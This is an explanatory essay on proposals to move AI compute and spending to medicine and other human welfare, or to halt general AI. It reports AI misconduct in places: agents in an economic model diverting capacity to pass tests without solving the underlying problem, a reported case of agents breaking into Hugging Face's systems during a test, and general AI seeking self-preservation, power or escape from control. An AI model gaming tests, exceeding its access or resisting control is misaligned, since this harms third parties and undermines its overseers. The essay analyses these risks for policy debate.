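# Whether computing resources should go to human welfare rather than to general artificial intelligence

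## What the proposal is and what resources it concerns

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that society should stop, or at least slow, the effort to build general AI, meaning machines that can do most of what a human mind can do. They want the chips, electricity and money used for it to go instead to things that improve human life directly, above all medicine and whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain). Most of them also think general AI is dangerous to build, because nobody yet knows how to make such a machine reliably pursue what its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Their opponents reply that general AI would be the fastest way to get those same benefits, and that holding back alone would be too risky for any firm or country.

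### What compute is

Compute is processing capacity. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A looser measure is the number of chips and the power they draw.

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes all those changes at once. For a chatbot, it repeats this over trillions of fragments of text, called tokens. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes only the first of these steps. The computer runs an input through the model to produce an output, without changing the parameters.

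By a common rule of thumb, training a chatbot takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running it takes about two. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. A 1,000-token answer would take 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³, or 2 × 10¹⁴. The training run would equal thirty billion answers, which a service giving a billion answers a day would reach in a month. Real models differ from these figures in both directions, but the arithmetic explains why a halt to training new general models would not free all the compute now in use, much of which runs existing models.

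Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and the same chip can do this quickly for different programs. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is also a neural network, trained in much the same way as a chatbot. A brain simulation is a different sort of program, but it also multiplies and adds over an enormous table of numbers. The computer stores a state for every simulated neuron. At each tiny step of simulated time, it multiplies the signals arriving from other neurons by their weights, adds up the results, and updates the state.

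The chips do not suit every use equally well. A large brain simulation may spend more time moving data between chips than calculating, and some molecular simulations need more precise arithmetic than the newest AI chips are best at. Anyone who turned a data centre over to such work would probably get less out of it than they would expect from its price. Still, an hour of chip time spent on a chatbot could have gone to a protein model, and the proposal rests on this opportunity cost.

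### How much of it there is

The most convenient public measure is capital expenditure, the money firms spend on lasting assets such as servers and buildings. Four American companies dominate this spending: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. At the end of July 2026, they planned to spend up to $745 billion that year, according to Morales (2026) in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the newest detailed count, put the total at $720–740 billion on 30 October: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In January the four had planned roughly $640 billion. The 2026 total is nearly three times the 2024 total, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Fitzgerald thinks spending is likely to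 reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

For comparison, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research in the United States, has $47.5 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The four firms plan to spend about fifteen times as much. At their third-quarter pace of just over $210 billion, they spend as much as the NIH's annual funding roughly every three weeks.

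That ratio is only a rough comparison. The New York Times found that most, but not all, of the capital spending goes to AI, as the International Business Times reported in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. Some AI spending also serves purposes other than general AI, such as ranking posts and targeting advertisements at Meta. The amount that could be redirected is therefore smaller than the headline total, but the published totals do not show by how much. The NIH, on the other side of the ratio, is one funder in one country, and most of its money pays for people. About 82% goes to grants and contracts, which support more than 300,000 researchers at over 2,500 institutions. Extra chips would help some of those researchers a great deal and others hardly at all.

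The two sums also come from different sources. Congress appropriates the NIH's money, while the firms invest theirs because they expect a return. Together with Oracle, the four firms spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. So the $720 billion is not idle money available for a better use. If a law removed the prospect of general AI, investors might keep much of the money, and somebody would have to tax it or give them a reason to spend it on medicine.

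Chips that the firms have already bought are easier to redirect, but they don't last long. Alphabet puts about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which have a useful life of around six years, and the rest into data centres, which last between seven and forty. The benefit of a one-time transfer of hardware would therefore fade within a few years unless someone kept paying for replacements. Redirecting chips would also take them away from paying customers. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeds supply.

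### General AI, narrow AI and emulation

General AI, also called AGI, is a system that can do most intellectual work a person can do. The same system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan an experiment, and could take up an unfamiliar task without its makers rebuilding it. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Many people worry about general AI because they expect it to improve its own design and so lead to superintelligence, perhaps quickly.

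Narrow AI means a system built for one kind of task, and AlphaFold is the usual example. Such a system can far surpass people at its task but is useless for anything else, and a person has to choose the problem and decide what to do with the answer. The line between narrow and general systems is harder to draw than this example suggests.

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. An emulated chemist would presumably still know chemistry and remember the original's childhood. Since an emulation could do any intellectual work a human can, some people regard it as general AI. Supporters of emulation see a difference because an emulation would inherit a human's motives, so engineers would not have to specify them.

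### Three versions of the proposal

People who say compute should go to human welfare can mean quite different things, so an objection that defeats one version of the proposal may not apply to another.

In the partial version, someone moves a share of compute, or of the money that buys it, to direct human benefit. Work on general AI continues with the remainder, so this version does not remove whatever danger general AI poses. A single firm or state can act without anyone else's agreement. A firm can give medical researchers time on its servers, and a state can buy computing time for its universities, or tax data centres and spend the proceeds on health. Even a small share is a large sum by the standards of medical research. One percent of the four firms' planned spending for 2026 would be a little over $7 billion, around 15% of the NIH budget.

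In the conditional version, nobody builds general AI until its developers can show that it is safe. A firm can bind itself to this condition, and a state can bind every firm on its territory, but stopping development everywhere requires all the states that host capable developers to act together. They would also need to agree on what counts as showing safety and who judges the evidence, because the ban would in effect be permanent if no one had the authority to declare the condition met.

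The permanent version rules out general AI altogether. All states would have to accept it, including those with no AI industry today, and every later government would have to keep it in force. It is the only version that gives up the possible benefits of general AI forever, so its defenders have the most to prove. They have to show either that nobody can ever make general AI safe or that people would be better off without it even if it were safe.

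Redirecting compute to human welfare and refraining from building general AI are separate acts. A government could ban general AI and let the freed chips be used for video games. The conditional and permanent versions of the ban are proposals about human welfare only if they include a plan for the freed compute.

### Where the idea comes from

The earliest precursor of the proposal is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that societies should try to delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones, so that the protection arrives first. He applied the idea to AI at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Toby Ord took it up in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that speeding up protective technology may be feasible where preventing a risky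 one is not. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a further reason in 2014. He argued that faster progress may be among the best ways to improve lives over the next few decades, but that growth must eventually run into physical limits, so for the far future the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the speed.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom recommended the rule of thumb of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential disaster, and the programmes he wanted to fund included mapping dangerous asteroids and monitoring epidemics. He warned that moral effort easily drifts into "feel-good projects" and away from work that would fix the worst ills. His aim differs somewhat from that of people who now want compute for medicine. By his standard, moving chips from general AI to cancer research is a gain mainly because it slows general AI. The cures would be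 welcome, but they do little for the survival of the species. Someone who uses Bostrom's rule to argue for better health is adding a second goal, and the two goals can conflict. For example, research that lets people engineer viruses may serve medicine while making the world less safe.

In 2023, several essays on AI risk forums described alternatives to general AI. One called for a shift to powerful narrow systems until alignment is solved.

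The idea reached a much wider public in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories want the prohibition to last until there is strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that they included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. Researchers have since begun to work out what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

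The statement's proposal has two conditions and covers only superintelligence, so a system about as capable as a person might be lawful under it. The organisers did not reject AI as such. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, they said that AI tools can still help people flourish and help solve pressing problems, but they did not ask anyone to move compute to those tools.

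### What a good future without general AI might contain

Another 2023 forum essay describes the alternative most fully. Its author had noticed that recent successes in AI governance were all about restriction, and wanted to give people something to build towards. The author also wanted to answer a belief, common among people who worry about AI, that the world will stagnate or collapse without general AI. People who believe this have a reason to accept some risk to get general AI sooner.

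The essay is mostly a list. It begins with abundant energy from solar and nuclear power, which the author thinks is held back more by regulation than by technology. It also includes longer lives, genetic engineering, space travel, the automation of dull labour by robots and existing AI, and cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It then turns to institutional reforms: a tax on land values, fewer occupational licences, new cities with their own rules, and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The author imagines such markets one day replacing the years-long regulatory approval of new drugs. The list ends with a fictional planet whose inhabitants are cleverer and cooperate better than people on Earth, and who do well without general AI.

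Compute plays a small part in this. Land taxes and licensing reform need legislators, and nuclear plants need permits and capital. Of the items listed, perhaps only automation, genetic engineering and life extension would gain much from a large new supply of chips. The essay argues that life without general AI could go well, and both the conditional and permanent versions of the proposal depend on that claim. It offers much less support for the claim that compute is what such a future lacks.

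Many commenters found the list unrealistic. One objected that a fictional planet is no evidence about the real one, which had just been through a pandemic and faces falling birth rates. Another argued that life extension, as its best-known enthusiast practises it, means improving biological markers that may not track ageing at all, and that nobody will know whether it worked until the person has grown old. The same commenter said that genetic screening had weak evidence behind it even for rare diseases, and that space travel relied on government contracts. A third commenter disputed the point about space travel at length. The more general objection underlying these complaints was that an ageing and shrinking population will produce fewer new ideas, so the likely future without general AI is stagnation.

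The author conceded most of this. The essay had described its contents as speculative, and the author had deliberately set pessimism aside to write it. In reply, the author said they were only applying the commenters' distrust of nearly every technology on the list to one more, the plan to build a superintelligence and keep it aligned. The author also conceded that anyone who thought the other technologies as hopeless as near-term alignment would have a much stronger case against a pause.

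The reply is fair as a demand for consistency, but it does not make anything on the list more likely to succeed. How much that matters depends on the version of the proposal. Under a conditional halt, life without general AI only has to be tolerable while the halt lasts, so slow progress on energy and disease might be enough. A permanent ban would require that progress to continue indefinitely. The author does not defend a permanent ban and holds that a good future will eventually need general AI.

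One commenter also said that doubting governments could agree to stop superintelligence is probably connected to doubting that societies will make progress on anything else, since people who hold the first doubt tend to hold the second. If states did jointly hold back from general AI, they would have shown that they can act together, which much of the list depends on.

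## The moral argument for redirecting compute

People who want compute to go to human welfare usually state only part of their argument. In full it has four premises:

1. Compute and the money that buys it are scarce, so whatever goes to general AI cannot go to anything else.
2. Building general AI carries a risk of catastrophe, and most of the people who would suffer from it never agreed to take that risk.
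3. People can get most of the welfare gains they hope for from general AI without building it.
4. Resources withheld from general AI would reach uses that improve human welfare.

The conclusion is that society should move compute from general AI to human welfare.

These premises are mostly factual, so the conclusion also needs a moral principle. One candidate is that people should put resources where they do the most good. Someone who accepts this will treat a catastrophe as a very large harm and weigh it against the benefits. Another candidate is that nobody may expose others to grave danger without their consent. That would be a reason to stop building general AI even if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harms, but it wouldn't determine how to use the chips.

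The partial version of the proposal would redirect a share of compute to human welfare and leave the rest for general AI. It depends only on premises 1 and 4, provided the redirected share does more good in its new use. Its defenders don't have to show that general AI is dangerous. Someone could expect great benefits from general AI and still think that the last one percent of spending on it adds very little.

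The conditional version, a halt until developers can show that general AI is safe, depends mainly on premise 2. It needs premise 3 only in a weak form, because people forgo the gains from general AI only while the halt lasts. Defenders of a permanent ban who cite danger have to show both that no later discovery could make general AI safe enough and that other technologies can replace it indefinitely. Not everyone accepts that other technologies can. *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, a 2023 essay, quotes a pessimist who expects a future without AI to be "short and grim", most likely because somebody uses synthetic biology to kill everyone. Premises 1 and 4 matter to either ban only if its supporters want it to improve people's lives as well as protect them.

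### The case for narrow AI

Another forum essay from 2023 argued directly for premise 3. It said the public debate offered a false choice between general AI, with a chance of extinction, and a future in which humanity leaves most of its potential unused until some disaster ends it. The essay proposed building powerful narrow systems instead and leaving general AI alone at least until someone solves alignment.

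The essay begins by conceding that general AI has the advantage in capability. A superintelligence that grew out of general AI would combine the abilities of every narrow system anyone could build, and could very likely do things that no network of narrow systems could. The author adds that developing many specialised systems may be harder and more expensive than developing one machine that makes all later improvements by itself.

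The author objected to general AI because it might become uncontrollable. The author thought it might arrive within a few years, too soon for anyone to solve alignment, and that above some level of intelligence a misaligned system would have a hugely negative expected value. The author argued that a set of narrow systems could together do more than a single machine at that level, without any of them becoming uncontrollable. The essay illustrates this with curves, but they are sketches that aren't based on measurements.

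The author argues that narrow systems would probably stay controllable. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, doesn't need a model of a world that contains AlphaFold, so the author expects it never to try to preserve itself or gain power. A general planner might do both, because survival and power help with almost any goal. Narrow AI also usually needs people to direct it, so controlling it means controlling those people, which the author considers difficult but probably possible. The author admits that developers could deliberately train a military system to preserve itself, that narrow systems could help people build weapons or run a surveillance state, and that many narrow systems interacting could come to behave like a general one.

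The author argues from history that specialised technology is enough. Cars cannot fly and aeroplanes are no use for a trip to the supermarket, yet together such machines have made a world that would look magical to someone from the seventeenth century. The author expects specialised technology to cure most diseases too, and values AlphaFold above chatbots. One commenter compared this to the body, which has more than 30 trillion cells but only about 200,000 unspecialised stem cells, which are unusually prone to becoming cancerous. The comparison illustrates safe specialisation well, although every specialised cell descends from an unspecialised one.

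The importance of the concession about superintelligence depends on the probability of catastrophe, *p*. Suppose that an aligned superintelligence would be worth 100, narrow AI 60, and a catastrophe −900. Building general AI is then worth 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, or 100 − 1,000*p*, so narrow AI is the better choice whenever *p* is above 4%. If narrow AI were worth only 10, the threshold would rise to 9%. If narrow AI were worth 60 but a catastrophe were −100 instead of −900, the threshold would be 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the severity of a catastrophe can matter more than how close narrow AI comes to matching general AI. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, though estimates vary widely.

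The calculation also leaves out the option of using narrow AI now and building general AI later, once it is safe. That option favours the conditional version. The author recommends narrow AI for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but also suspects that nobody can ever prove that a self-improving system is aligned. If so, a conditional halt that demands proof would never end.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contains a case against premise 3. General AI could raise the return on research because it would help with discovery in every field. Economic growth has historically accompanied better health and education, and DeepMind expects that correlation to continue. But it claims these benefits only for general AI that firms deploy safely, widely and cost-effectively, and premise 2 is that safe deployment is in doubt.

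### Objections to general AI as a goal

Someone who finds the risk of extinction far-fetched can still object to general AI as a goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways the goal misleads the field. People use the term "AGI" as if they agreed on its meaning, but they don't. The vagueness makes bad science easier, since nobody can refute a claim about an undefined ability. Definitions that look technical hide political and ethical choices. Money and luck, more than merit, determine which goals researchers adopt. Appeals to generality let engineers put off deciding what a system is for. The communities a system will affect, along with experts in other disciplines, have little say in its design.

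Even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of large firms, which gives industry a built-in advantage in setting the field's goals. The kind of hardware available matters too. An earlier researcher argued that neural networks revived in the 2010s largely because chips good at parallel processing were available. By the same reasoning, a sudden gift of AI chips to medicine might steer medical researchers towards the problems those chips can handle, whether or not they are the most important ones.

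Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI research pursue a larger number of more specific goals, and that more people help choose them. They suggest that compute could be "more evenly distributed among diverse goals and approaches within AI" instead of going mostly to general AI. This would be a partial redirection, with the compute staying inside AI research. If the field must have one overarching goal, they want it to be the benefit of human beings.

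Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that general AI only needs a better definition. They accept that work such as another group's proposal for graded levels of general AI, modelled on the levels of driving automation, avoids some of the traps. They still reject the goal, because people are often drawn to it by the wish for a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the term's cultural pull will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines it. One of them, Eryk Salvaggio, said in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that the vagueness itself is very useful.

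The argument supports variety in research more strongly than it supports redirecting compute to human welfare. A firm could follow every recommendation about specificity and variety and still use its chips for a dozen well-defined products that don't improve anyone's health.

In *On Artificial General Intelligence*, Heather Douglas asks why anyone should build general AI at all. A philanthropic fund had invited essays partly on when it would arrive, and Douglas objects that this treats it like an asteroid, when it will exist only if people choose to make it. She thinks task-specific systems are more useful because their makers can tell whether they work. A program that screens tissue samples for cancer, for example, is either right or wrong about each sample. General AI is harder to test because nobody has a list of all the intellectual tasks people care about, and nobody can define success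 for some of them, such as ethical judgment. Douglas also argues that people learn what matters through pain, grief and love, which a machine would lack.

A commenter replied that a machine can learn from any goal its makers can score, such as raising a company's profits in a simulation, and that a general system needs less data for each new task. The commenter also doubted that Douglas's question had a practical answer. Humanity could decline to build general AI, but no single funder or firm can decline on everyone's behalf, and the incentives to build it are immense. Douglas questioned whether those incentives were even substantial, but her doubt is hard to defend now given what four companies are spending. Her point about choice doesn't depend on the size of the incentives. If people choose to build general AI, they owe everyone else a reason, and a large market is at best a small part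 of that reason.

### The appeal to consent

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* made that demand a condition. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in." As of July 2026, the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

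The two conditions for lifting the ban are independent. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would hold until the public wanted it lifted. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that no developer had asked humanity "if this is OK". *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, an essay by one of the signatories, argues that without a global consensus, the outcome would be unfair because everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

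A US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement found that 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but someone who wants more regulation, or has no opinion, may still want the technology soon. A poll in one country is also weak evidence of what the rest of the world would accept, and the statement includes no test for when buy-in counts as strong.

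Consent is a demanding standard for any new technology. Societies adopted cars without a vote, even though cars kill people who never chose to drive. A defender of the statement can answer that societies can change their minds about cars but could not recover from extinction. The harder problem is that delaying general AI also affects people who never agreed to wait, including sick people who might have lived if the technology had arrived sooner. If building general AI and delaying it both required everyone's consent, neither would be permissible.

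Several signatories accept something close to premise 3 and want something else built instead of superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, asked for the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked for controllable tools that help people today.

### Scarcity and the price of risk

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) says the trillion dollars that large technology companies have invested since the AI boom began "could have been used for anything", and suggests renewable energy, new drugs and housing. That was true before the companies spent the money, but they now own buildings full of servers, which have far fewer uses than money.

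Data centres also use scarce power and land. Using a financial model, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that getting a data centre powered quickly affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do. *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* describes local complaints that data centres take land while housing is short and add to already high energy prices. If a company cancelled a data centre, homes and factories waiting for the same grid connection would benefit directly, but a malaria clinic on another continent would not.

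Still, scarcity alone doesn't show that anyone is using compute badly. Holidays and advertising also take resources that could be used for something else. Economists usually rely on prices to weigh competing uses, on the assumption that buyers bear the costs of what they buy. Critics of AI spending need a reason to think that the price of chips leaves out some of those costs.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, supplies one in the form of an economic model. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, programs that act on their own. Each agent spends some of the capacity on useful work and diverts the rest to something its owner doesn't value, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. If *X* is the total amount diverted across the economy, *q*(*X*) is the probability of a common loss, after which everyone keeps only a fraction *ρ* of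 their income. The share of income people can expect to keep is

*m*(*X*) = 1 − *q*(*X*) + *ρq*(*X*).

With a 10% chance of losing half of all income, *m* is 1 − 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.95. A single investor who adds capacity changes *X* too little to notice and so takes the risk as given, but all the investors together raise the risk for everybody. The higher risk does further harm by encouraging the agents to divert more, because a common loss reduces the reward for useful work but does not affect their test scores. In the single-industry version of the model, under conditions that Pinter specifies, the market buys too much AI capacity and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off.

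Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of AI agents harming other firms. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking abilities, which Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in.

The result can reverse when the model has two industries. In one numerical example, more AI capacity in device-making makes software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, the agents in that industry return to useful work, and total diversion falls, which means the market had bought too little capacity for making devices. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values for the one-industry economy, and their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger from the common risk for now. Critics can therefore cite Pinter's model as a reason to distrust the price of chips, but it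 doesn't show how much compute to move, and the right direction can vary from case to case. In the model, welfare rises when resources shift from AI capacity to checking what the agents do. Pinter doesn't consider spending the savings on medicine.

### What one percent would buy

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026. One percent of that is $7.25 billion, which would save 1.45 million lives if saving a life costs $5,000.

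A starting price of $5,000 per life saved is realistic. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) puts the average cost per life saved at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives the same figures, which cover grants from 2022 to 2024.

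The cost of saving a life would rise as charities spent the $7.25 billion, because they can fund the cheapest opportunities only once. GiveWell illustrates this with a hypothetical programme that distributes mosquito nets. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250, at $8,000 each. Costs also vary between real grants. In March 2024 GiveWell funded one charity's malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, at about $3,500 per life saved, and the same charity's work in Togo at $6,500.

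According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the organisation directed $427 million in 2025 to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives. One percent of the four companies' spending is 17 times that $427 million. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so even preventing every malaria death would not save 1.45 million lives in a year, a number equal to about a third of all deaths of young children in low- and middle-income countries.

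Costs already rise as GiveWell spends its present budget. GiveWell reported on its blog that in 2025 it generally considered grants that did at least eight times as much good per dollar as a fixed benchmark, while its average dollar did sixteen times as much. If the same two-to-one ratio holds for lives saved, the least effective grants cost around $10,000 per life. At that cost, $7.25 billion would save 725,000 lives, and at $20,000 per life it would save about 360,000. Nobody knows what the cost per life would be at that scale, but the money would do a great deal of good even at several times today's cost.

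The same $7.25 billion in idle chips would save none of these people, because the owner would have to sell the chips before the money could pay for mosquito nets or nurses. If another general AI developer bought them, the proceeds could pay for nets, but general AI would have as much compute as before. If a ban kept such developers from buying, the chips would lose many of their most eager buyers and sell for less than $7.25 billion.

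The alternative is to keep the chips and run medical software on them, but this helps only where researchers lack computing power. Dubach (2026) estimates in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* that training AlphaFold 2 took 128 of Google's AI chips 11 days and cost less than $1 million. At that price, $7.25 billion would pay for more than 7,000 such runs, so a shortage of chips can hardly have held protein prediction back.

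### Whether the money would move

Premise 4 is doubtful because the companies are investing for a return, and they expect part of that return to come from general AI. Much of the money is borrowed on the same expectation. Fortune (2026) reported that technology companies took out $182 billion in loans for data centres in 2025, double the 2024 amount. A bank that lends for a data centre expects to be repaid from what the data centre's customers pay. It would not make the same loan for mosquito nets, because the families who receive them pay nothing. If governments ruled out general AI, much of this lending might stop, and investors would put their remaining money into the next most profitable thing.

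One reply is that only part of the return comes from general AI. Companies also earn money from cloud services and advertising, and some investors would pay for chips to design drugs. Some spending would therefore continue under a ban. But it would go to whichever narrow systems sell, and companies earn little from people who can't afford medicine.

A better reply is that the money pays for resources others could use. If companies stopped building data centres, engineers, electricity and construction crews would become cheaper for everyone else. Hospitals and drug makers would benefit, but so would casinos. Lower prices alone would not direct the resources to welfare, so somebody would still have to pay for that use.

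A government could do that with a tax on the four companies' capital spending. A 1% levy would raise about $7.25 billion a year if they didn't cut back in response, and the law could assign the money to health. Premise 4 would then hold for the amount raised. But the levy raises money only while the companies keep spending, so it suits the partial version of the proposal and leaves nearly all of the danger in place. A ban would reduce the danger more, but it would also eliminate most of the revenue.

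Supporters of a ban can respond by dropping premise 4. If general AI might kill everyone, stopping it is worthwhile even if every dollar goes back to the investors. This position is consistent, but it supports only the ban, and the cures would need another source of money. Governments could pay for them out of ordinary taxes today, whatever happens to AI.

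## Where narrow systems end and general AI begins

A ban on general AI, or a tax that exempts medical software, needs a definition of what it covers. AlphaFold is clearly narrow, and a machine that could run a drug company by itself would clearly be general, but much of the software that biologists and doctors use in 2026 falls between the two.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed one possible dividing line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay arguing that governments should stop the development of general AI. He writes that general AI in its full form combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people.

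Autonomy is independence of action. A route planner has little autonomy because the driver decides whether to follow its route, while a self-driving car has much more. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, including its ability to take on new kinds. Intelligence is competence at mental tasks, however few, so a chess program is highly intelligent but barely general.

Aguirre counts a system as full general AI only if it matches top experts on essentially all mental tasks, which no individual can do. He compares this to the combined abilities of a large group of experts. A machine that could do most of one ordinary person's intellectual work would count as general AI in the usual sense, but he would give it a lower grade. In early 2025, he thought the best chatbots had already reached the average human level.

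The combination matters for control because each property removes a different safeguard. A chess program may make moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess, whereas developers can't list in advance even the kinds of things a general system will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it acquired abilities the company had neither predicted nor intended. When a person approves each step, an unexpected action is only a suggestion that the person can reject, but an autonomous system carries it out. Supervisors might still catch the mistake if they understood the work better than the system did, but they lose that advantage when the system outperforms every expert.

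A system that lacks one of the three properties leaves people with one of the safeguards, so Aguirre is willing to treat it as a tool. Such tools can include general-purpose models about as capable as a person, if people are guaranteed to stay in control of them. He therefore permits more than the 2023 essay that called for powerful narrow systems instead of general ones.

It is hard to see how any current chatbot could come with the guarantee of control that the proviso requires, since Aguirre also writes that general systems, as developers make them now, are unpredictable in practice and even in principle. Yet he lists advanced coding assistants among his examples of tools. Whoever turned the definition into law would have to decide how much assurance is enough and where "high" begins for each of the three properties, since all of them come in degrees. Aguirre would also cap the compute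 that AI systems may use, a limit that can be stated as a number.

### Hard cases

AlphaFold surpasses people at predicting protein shapes but has neither breadth nor autonomy. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and her colleagues used AlphaFold 2's structures and older software to find unknown relatives of the CRISPR enzyme Cas13, the Innovative Genomics Institute reported. Biologists usually search for such relatives by comparing sequences, which can miss proteins whose sequences have diverged but whose shapes remain similar. The researchers chose the problem and decided what to do with the matches.

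A biological foundation model is harder to classify, because its makers train it on a broad range of biological data without one particular use in mind. Stanford Engineering's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* describes one such model, Evo 2, which learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life. Drug Discovery News reports that it can tell harmless from harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy. It also picks out the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. Researchers have used it to design working viruses that infect bacteria, after first training it further on the genomes of related viruses. Its makers did not build the original model for any one of these tasks, so it lacks the predictable scope by which Aguirre recognises narrow AI. But it can't draft a contract, and it does nothing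 until somebody enters a sequence, so it is a tool on the three-property test. A tool that designs viruses can still be dangerous if someone misuses it, even though it has no autonomy.

The size of such a model doesn't determine whether it is narrow or general either. One recent example has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of what a chatbot with 100 billion parameters would need for 10 trillion tokens.

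A language model that plans experiments is general and, on many tasks, competent. Its autonomy depends on the software around it. The model is an adviser if a chemist asks it for a plan and then carries the plan out, but an agent if a programmer puts it in a loop that runs each suggestion, feeds back the result and asks for the next step. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites agents that have taken chemical syntheses from a stated objective to a written report. The adviser and the agent can have identical parameters, so an inspector who examined only the trained model could not tell which side of Aguirre's line it was on.

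A general assistant for doctors might summarise a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis and draft a letter to a specialist. It is a tool because the doctor decides whether to sign the prescription. If doctors come to accept ninety-nine suggestions in a hundred without reading them, the assistant becomes in effect an autonomous system, even though they still sign and its code hasn't changed. Allowing the assistant also means allowing somebody to train a general-purpose model, which is one of the uses of computing that the proposal is meant to redirect.

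A group of narrow systems can add up to a general one, as the 2023 essay conceded. Suppose a laboratory connects a protein predictor, a literature search, a toxicity model and a robot that mixes chemicals. If each output goes to the next program in a fixed order, the whole is a longer narrow system, and its makers can say what it will do. If a scientist decides what to run next, she supplies the generality. But if another program chooses the problems and picks a system to solve each one, that program supplies the generality, and the narrow parts don't restrain it. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a forum essay, predicts that a thousand separate narrow networks would beat a single general one given equal data and compute. It doesn't explain who or what would assign work to each network.

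Whole-brain emulation is the most awkward case, because supporters of the proposal want to spend compute on it. An emulation would have a person's generality and, if its makers let it act, a person's autonomy. One emulation of an ordinary person would not be intelligent enough to meet Aguirre's definition. But he points out that an AI system's owners can run it faster on more hardware and copy it along with what it has learned, and the same would be true of an emulation. A thousand fast copies of good scientists would come close to the group of experts in his definition. An exemption for emulation therefore has to rest on something other than generality, autonomy and intelligence, such as the expectation that a copied human would keep human motives.

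### Whether narrow systems could try to preserve themselves

The 2023 essay predicted that narrow systems would stay controllable because a system like AlphaFold needs no model of a world that contains itself. The conclusion is right for AlphaFold, but its training gives a stronger reason. Training scored each prediction by how close it came to a known protein shape. AlphaFold's output did not affect whether anyone would run it again, so a tendency towards self-preservation would not have improved its score.

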